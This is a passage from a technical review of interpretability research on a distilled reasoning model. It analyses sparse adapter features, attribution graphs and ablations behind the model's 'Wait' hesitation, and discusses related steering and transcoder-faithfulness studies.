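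The same calculation matters more for the hybrid, whose accuracy would rise from 56% to 72% on MATH500 and from 35.5% to 51% on AMC23, but only from 5% to 9% on AIME25. On the easier benchmarks, some of the adapters' advantage over the hybrid may therefore come from keeping the text coherent rather than from restoring better reasoning. Truncation also shortens the hybrid's answers, so its tendency to finish early isn't the only reason for their low average length. A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, would be an easy way to test how well the hybrid performs when it doesn't loop.

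### Does the training data explain the remaining gap?

The adapters' remaining shortfall in accuracy is comparable to that of the skyline, which has no sparsity constraint, so sparsity can't be the main reason for it. Hu and colleagues suggest that differences in training data are responsible. But other features of the training could also contribute. Both the skyline and the adapters were trained on fixed text, in samples shorter than 10,000 tokens, and neither was trained to continue from its own mistakes.

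The adapters fell into loops more often than the skyline, however. The skyline did so in 1.2% of responses, the dense transcoder (presumably an adapter trained without the sparsity penalty) in 1.6%, and the five sparse adapters in 3.3% to 12.1%. The data they all shared can't explain this difference, so sparsity seems to make long answers less stable, even if it reduces accuracy only slightly on these benchmarks.

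Theory also gives a reason to treat the two surrogates differently. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that next-token training doesn't make growing errors over long outputs inevitable, and that they may come from the data, architecture or optimisation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where no model of the kind being trained can match the target exactly. Error growth is harder to avoid in that case. The skyline could match the target exactly, but a sparse adapter almost certainly can't, so more or better data might close the gap for the skyline but not for the adapters.

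The most direct test would change only the source of the training text. On Hugging Face, nathu0 has also released a dataset of about 55,000 OpenThoughts3 samples. The target model could answer the questions in this dataset, and Hu and colleagues could then train a new skyline and new adapters on its answers, keeping the number of samples, length limit and settings the same. If both came much closer to the target's accuracy, the source of the training text would explain most of the gap. If only the skyline improved, the adapters' design would be limiting their accuracy.

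If neither improved, the next step would be to vary the amount of text and the length limit. A further experiment could have each surrogate generate its own answers during training and train it to match the target's next-token distribution at every position. Only this version would train the surrogates on how the target continues after mistakes like theirs.

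## What the adapter features show about reasoning training

The replacement model behaves enough like the target that its adapter features may describe what distillation changed in the MLPs. Hu and colleagues sorted the features of the L0 = 1.4 adapter into broad classes, then traced the model's habit of writing "Wait" and reconsidering. Only a small share of the features seem specific to reasoning. The habit depends mostly on about 2.4% of all features, and the researchers found no sign that the model checks its answer before hesitating.

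### What the features respond to

Hu and colleagues collected each feature's strongest activations on the 5,000 held-out samples, which contain about 37 million tokens. For each of 7,000 features, 250 from each layer, they gave the language model GPT-5-mini up to ten of these examples and the tokens that the feature most promotes. GPT-5-mini then assigned the feature to a class.

| Class | Share of features | Typical content |
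|---|---|---|
| General language | about 48% | Punctuation, common words, connectives such as "therefore" |
| Technical content | about 37% | Notation and vocabulary from mathematics, science and code |
| Reasoning-specific | 8.6% | Hesitation, self-correction, checking, thinking aloud |
| Uninterpretable | the rest | No clear pattern |

Some of the reasoning features promote words like "Wait", and others activate on particular words or phrases. A third kind responds to a stage of the reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption.

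GPT-5-mini also classified MLP neurons from the base and target models. It judged 3% to be reasoning-specific in both, and slightly more to be technical in the target than in the base. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning training had a relatively small effect on the model's overall computation. But similar shares don't show that the neurons stayed the same, because the share would still be 3% if a hundred neurons stopped responding to hesitation and a hundred others started.

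### Did training mostly add knowledge?

Technical features greatly outnumber reasoning features, so Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training works more by increasing domain knowledge than by adding reasoning mechanisms. They call the count a rough proxy, and there are several reasons to doubt the inference.

All the examples come from reasoning about mathematics, code and science. A feature that fires on the first item of any list would appear to be about mathematics if most lists in the text were mathematical. The choice of text is unlikely to explain the whole result, however, because technical content was more common among adapter features than among neurons in either model.

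The labels are also imprecise. Hu and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to count "therefore" as language and "let x be" as technical, even though distillation may have changed how the model uses such phrases to organise an argument. One feature in the code group promotes "fast", "quickly" and "rapidly", and two of its four published examples come from a counting argument. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature and used it to identify texts that activate the feature. It was right 82% to 84% of the time for the strongest activations, but only 69% to 73% for activations sampled uniformly, where guessing would give 50%. Labels based on the strongest examples, like those in the table, may therefore describe a feature's usual activity less well than its strongest activity.

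Even perfect labels would not measure how much the features affect the model. Suppose that 8 of 100 features concern reasoning and fire on 1% of tokens each, while the other 92 fire on 0.1% each. The reasoning features would account for 47% of all activations. They could matter even more if they fired at the points where the model either stops or continues.

A technical feature doesn't have to contain knowledge, either. One that fires on an equals sign might make the model more likely to recheck the calculation. Removing all the technical features and measuring accuracy would be a better test, especially if it compared questions that need a particular fact with questions that need many steps. Hu and colleagues ran removal experiments for hesitation, but not for technical content.

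### Following one "Wait"

An *attribution graph* is an estimate of what led to one prediction. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active adapter features and the scores of possible next tokens. Each edge shows the estimated contribution of one node to another. Hu and colleagues calculate the edges with relevance propagation, which starts from a node's value and works backwards through the network, dividing the value at each step among the inputs that produced it.

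The base MLPs have no nodes in the graph, but contributions can pass through them. For example, if a feature adds 1 directly to the input of a later feature and another 0.5 by changing a base MLP's output, the edge between the two features is 1.5. The graph shows what the adapters contribute but doesn't break down the base model's own computation.

Hu and colleagues built a graph for the first problem of the 2025 AIME I, which is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 and 97 equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model correctly gave the sum as 70, and its most probable next token was "Wait".

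The largest contributions to "Wait" came from *hesitation output features*, whose decoder directions promote hesitation words. Very few other adapter features contributed to these features. Some of their input came from *template features*, which fire only on the prompt's formatting tokens, and the rest from token embeddings through the base model's weights. Earlier hesitation words in the response also contributed directly to "Wait". Hu and colleagues think this may be induction, a model's tendency to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

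They found no meaningful contribution from the answer "70", and no adapter features for checking the result or expressing uncertainty. The graphs looked similar when the model produced "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse it. This makes "Wait" look more like a general habit than a response to a suspected mistake.

However, the graph could miss some kinds of checking. A very sparse adapter may leave out weak features, and the model might compare intermediate results without using the final number. The graph also doesn't show how fine-tuning changed attention. Venhoff and colleagues point out that a heuristic for coordinating many reasoning steps would be hard to break down into individual linear features. If the decision to check an answer is such a heuristic, a graph for one token might show only its last step.

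### Removing and adding the features

To test the explanation drawn from the graph, Hu and colleagues searched all 229,376 features for the two kinds found in it. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, and found 4,812 of these. Another 811 counted as template features because at least 80% of their strongest examples occurred at the same position in the chat template, such as the marker that opens the user's turn.

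They removed these 5,623 features from the full adapter, and separately added them to the hybrid model, which rarely hesitates and gives short answers.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | near 0 |
| Hybrid + template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid + hesitation output features | 1.5 |
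| Hybrid + both groups | 8.2 |

Removing both groups also shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than adding or removing these 5,623.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in "wait" is partly built into the experiment, because they selected most of the features for promoting hesitation words. The shorter responses are better evidence that the features matter. Going by the averages, removing the features cut the uses of "wait" per response from about 43 to about 2 and shortened the response by 4,300 tokens. That is roughly 100 tokens for each lost "wait", about what we would expect if each one began a short new passage of reasoning.

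The two groups clearly work together, since the rates for adding each group alone sum to only 1.7. This could happen if, for example, a feature computed ReLU(t + c − 1.5), where t is 1 if a template feature has fired and c is 1 if the text is at a natural place to pause. Either signal alone gives zero, but both together give 0.5. The template features could be marking the conversation as one that calls for extended reasoning, and attention could carry that signal to later tokens. Loos and Eberle also found in their cache experiments that template tokens can carry learned behaviour.

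The rate of 8.2 is higher than the full adapter's. Adding about 5,000 more features that fire just before hesitation words lowered it to the full adapter's level without changing response length. Hu and colleagues suggest that these features make the model vary what it writes at those points.

They describe the two original groups of features as necessary and sufficient for hesitation. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, because some hesitation remains without them, and they are sufficient only in a model that already has the target's attention. More hesitation also doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Removing the features left accuracy unchanged on MATH500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond but shortened responses by more than 50% across the benchmarks. On AMC23, responses fell from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens.

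Accuracy on AIME25 fell from 26% to 20%, but the benchmark has only 30 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Reconsidering plausibly helps most on the hardest problems, where a first attempt is more likely to be wrong. Much of the hesitation on the other benchmarks seems unnecessary.

### Backtracking signals in the base model

Hesitation output features get much of their input from token embeddings through the base model's weights, so the base model may already represent something these features use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a signal of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

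The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning traces, in which GPT-4o had marked where the distilled model backtracked. For each model they computed a vector from the layer-10 activations h:

```
v = mean of h 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking − mean of h over all traces
```

This window usually covers the beginning of the sentence before the backtracking. The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the *base* model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect in the base model.

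Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation for backtracking. The base vector doesn't directly promote "wait" or "but", so the distilled model's later layers must turn the signal into hesitation. Hu and colleagues found hesitation output features that could do this in the model they studied. However, the two studies share an author and use different models, and neither tests whether hesitation features respond to a direction like this one.

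The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is present in many contexts, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. Steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at small ones, which may mean that several signals normally combine. Adding random noise also increased the use of "Wait", but much less than steering did. The result for the base model depends on counting "wait" and "hmm", which would miss revisions worded differently.

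Crosscoder studies have also found hesitation features that behave differently in base and reasoning models. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025), Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders on three distilled Qwen models, including the 7B model that Hu and colleagues studied. They found features for self-reflection, but changing the relevant ones did not make the base model correct itself more. They believe the base model's version of these features represents only the word "wait". This supports the view that a feature can be present in a model without controlling its behaviour.

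Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that suppress hesitation as well as those that promote it. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues used. At the token just before "wait", they estimated each feature's contribution to the probability of "wait":

```
contribution of feature j ≈ f_j × (d_j · g)
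```

Here f_j is the feature's activation, d_j is its decoder direction in the distilled model, and g is the gradient, the direction of activation change that most increases the probability of "wait". The researchers kept the 50 features with the most positive contributions, which promote "wait", and the 50 with the most negative, which suppress it. Both groups contained many features shared with the base model. The suppressing group had more features specific to the distilled model, but the researchers acknowledge that crosscoders can label shared features as specific to one model.

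Hu and colleagues selected only features that promote hesitation, so they may have missed others that help control it. They could also find and remove adapter features that suppress "wait". If the model then hesitated more, fine-tuning would have taught it both when to reconsider and when to stop.

Troitskii and colleagues also steered the distilled model with four of their features, one at a time, on 100 MATH500 problems. Before steering, the model answered 81 correctly.

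| Feature's usual effect on "wait" | Accuracy when steered | Median increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses | 84% | 28% |
| Suppresses | 81% | 39% |
| Suppresses | 79% | 21% |
| Promotes | 61% | 45% |

The three suppressing features made responses longer without greatly affecting accuracy, so response length doesn't depend only on how strongly the model favours "wait". But each steering vector had 1.5 times the magnitude of the activation it was added to. Such a large change could lengthen a response simply by disrupting it, so a random vector of the same magnitude would be a useful control.

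### Does the target use the same mechanism?

Removing and adding features shows how the *replacement model* works. To test whether the result applies to the target, Hu and colleagues ran the target with a modified adapter that subtracts what the 5,623 features would normally add. Subtracting a feature's output is the same as removing the feature in the replacement model, but in the target this is true only if the feature accurately estimates what the target's MLP adds.

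Subtracting the full estimate made the target's output incoherent, so Hu and colleagues subtracted half of it. Responses became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than in the replacement model. Hu and colleagues suspect that subtracting the full estimate fails because it changes the states that the adapter's encoders take as input.

Suppose the target's MLP adds 4 along some direction and a feature normally estimates this correctly. After subtraction in earlier layers, the feature receives an unfamiliar state and estimates 7.

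| Strength of subtraction | What remains of the target's 4 |
|---|---|
| Half | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 |
| Full | 4 − 7 = −3 |

The full subtraction has introduced a new error instead of removing a feature. Removing a feature in the replacement model can't cause this kind of error.

The half-strength result shows that the features can control hesitation in the target, but not that the target computes hesitation the way the adapter does. Subtracting directions that promote "Wait" should make the word less likely in almost any model that can produce it. If subtracting the same directions at randomly chosen tokens reduced hesitation less, that would be better evidence that the features activate where the target's own mechanism acts.

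The earlier comparison of the features' inputs with each model's hidden states is also indirect. It suggests that the target has much of the information the features need, but its MLPs could still use that information differently.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note, shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism. The layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. When one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that particular input that the original layer does not have.

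The sparsity penalty makes this worthwhile, because a single feature can replace three. A simplified version shows why the two mechanisms are not equivalent:

| First three inputs | Original layer | One memorised feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

The memorised feature reproduces the repeated input exactly. But changing the first coordinate changes all three outputs, whereas in the original layer it changes only one.

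Adapter training involves similar repetition. Any template tokens before the user's question follow the same text in every sample, so the target's activations at those tokens are always identical. The adapter could learn a few features that reproduce the target's output there without computing it the way the target's MLPs do. The rest of the response might then receive the right signal from features that misrepresent how the target works. Template tokens after the question are less prone to this problem because their activations vary with the question.

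Transcoders can also skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network's first layer computes the parts needed for the XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, reproduced every output using only first-layer features. The researchers explain in a longer online account that these features work as a lookup table. The real network cannot compute the answer if its second layer's only neuron is disabled, but the transcoder uses no features in that layer.

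An ordinary per-layer transcoder did not skip the second layer in this experiment, which is somewhat reassuring for transcoder adapters because they also write only to their own layers. But an early adapter can write a direction that later layers carry forward, so training could move some of the computation to the wrong layer. The hidden-state and bridging losses are meant to discourage this.

A transcoder can be very accurate and recover much of a network's real structure without finding its exact neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time. They gave a transcoder the same number of features and the same sparsity, and its normalised squared error was only 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest transcoder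 direction was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, at 0.465.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this problem in an ordinary language model by comparing Jacobians. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone reached about the same similarity, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained a million-feature transcoder from a different random start, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run.

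Adapters approximate a different function and also learn from the model's final predictions, so these figures may not carry over. Training a second adapter from a different random start would help show which findings are stable. The individual features would probably change, and the shares of technical and reasoning features might too. The hesitation result is easier to check because Hu and colleagues' selection rules don't depend on finding the same features again. The researchers could apply the rules to the new adapter, remove the features that qualify, and see whether responses shorten by about the same amount.
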